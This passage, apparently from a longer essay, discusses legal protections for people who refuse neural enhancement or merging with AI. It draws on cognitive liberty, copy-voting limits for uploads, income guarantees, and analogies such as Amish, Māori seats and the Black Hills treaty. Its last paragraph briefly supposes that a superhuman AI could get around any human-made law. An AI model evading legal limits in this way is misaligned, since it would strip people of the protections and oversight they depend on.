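### A right to remain unenhanced

Some ethicists want human rights law to recognise cognitive liberty, the right to make one's own decisions about one's brain. Zhao and Lin trace this proposal to Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno. They also report a reply from the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, who thinks existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main dangers. On either view, nobody could force Ana to get an implant or stop her from choosing one.

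A right of this kind would not change the figures in the model. Each person is already free to refuse, but everyone still merges because refusing leaves them further and further behind. UNESCO's rule against implicit coercion is meant to cover more, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a law firm promotes whoever wins the most cases. If the winners all have implants, every ambitious lawyer there will want one, even though the firm has never mentioned implants.

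A stronger right would forbid employers to favour enhanced people, but this could deny benefits to others. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 patients die under an unenhanced surgeon and 10 under an enhanced one. If a hospital had to treat the two surgeons as equals, 10 more patients would die for every 1,000 operations it gave to the unenhanced one. Most patients would want the hospital to choose the better surgeon.

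Erler and Müller think even some compulsory use might be acceptable. An employer who ordered workers to have electrodes implanted would arguably violate their right to bodily integrity. But they compare requiring workers to wear a removable headset that helps them concentrate to requiring them to take training courses, which many employers already do. They allow that requiring the headset might still violate workers' cognitive liberty. A right that made all pressure to improve illegal would forbid much that people now accept.

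Protecting people's basic position in society would be more workable than protecting their success in every competition. Unmerged people could lose jobs to merged ones but keep their vote, income, medical care and access to the courts. The guarantee of 8 represents roughly this, and anyone who wanted to merge still could.

About 400,000 Amish in the United States already live somewhat like this, limiting their use of technology while remaining full citizens. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, though Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. But the Amish can still sell furniture and farm produce to their neighbours, which unmerged people might be unable to do in an economy run by superhuman AI.

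### Rights for people who stay

People can gain power without giving up their protected status. Native Americans became citizens in 1924 without leaving their tribes, and Canada gave First Nations people the federal vote in 1960 without requiring them to give up their status. The idea of "citizens plus" went further by adding treaty rights to the ordinary rights of citizens. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes the assumption that people who cannot beat ever-growing technology must join it. But permission to remain unmerged would not be enough if it left people powerless.

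Unmerged people would need votes that could affect the outcome. If every copy of an upload could vote, one person could outvote a town of 10,000 by making 10,001 copies of himself. A law could make all of a person's copies share one vote, or reserve some seats for unmerged people. New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori since 1867, though the original four were far fewer than the Māori population justified. Māori voters now choose whether to enrol on the Māori or the general roll and can later switch back, which makes leaving this separate legal position easier to reverse than most such exits.

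Unmerged people would also need an income that didn't depend on their work. It could come from owning a share of the AI economy, but the history of fee patents suggests that the share should be hard to lose. If Ana could sell her share or borrow against it, she might be as exposed as Tsomah was to taxes, debts and better-informed buyers. A share that paid her an income but couldn't be sold or seized would be safer, though it would come with the kind of restrictions that owners of trust land still complain about.

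Then she would need someone capable enough to represent her. An unmerged person might not understand a contract written by an AI system, but another AI system could explain it and negotiate for her. She would have to be able to choose and dismiss that system, which people on Canadian reserves could not do with an Indian agent.

Sceptics doubt that such arrangements could last. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to give less attention to citizens whose labour and taxes they no longer need. Competition between countries would make this worse. In the version of the model where a tax on merged people funds the guarantee, they end up with 8. A country with the same share of merged people but no guarantee could offer them 10.2, so many might move there and leave nobody to pay the tax.

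Written promises have often failed to protect people who had lost their power. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but the United States took the hills nine years later, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

The Royal Proclamation of 1763, however, is some evidence that legal protections can outlast the bargaining power that secured them. After the alliances behind it ended, governments ignored many Indigenous rights, but the Proclamation remained in law. Canadian courts have relied on it in modern land claims, and the 1982 constitution mentions it by name. Humans still have bargaining power over AI companies and governments, and can use it to secure commitments that their descendants will be able to invoke without it.

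Those commitments survived because the judges and voters who eventually honoured them were human and could recognise a wrong done to other humans. An AI system might not share that sense of obligation, and a superhuman one could find ways around any law humans wrote. But this objection applies almost as strongly to people who merged or uploaded, since they would need much the same legal protection as those who stayed behind.
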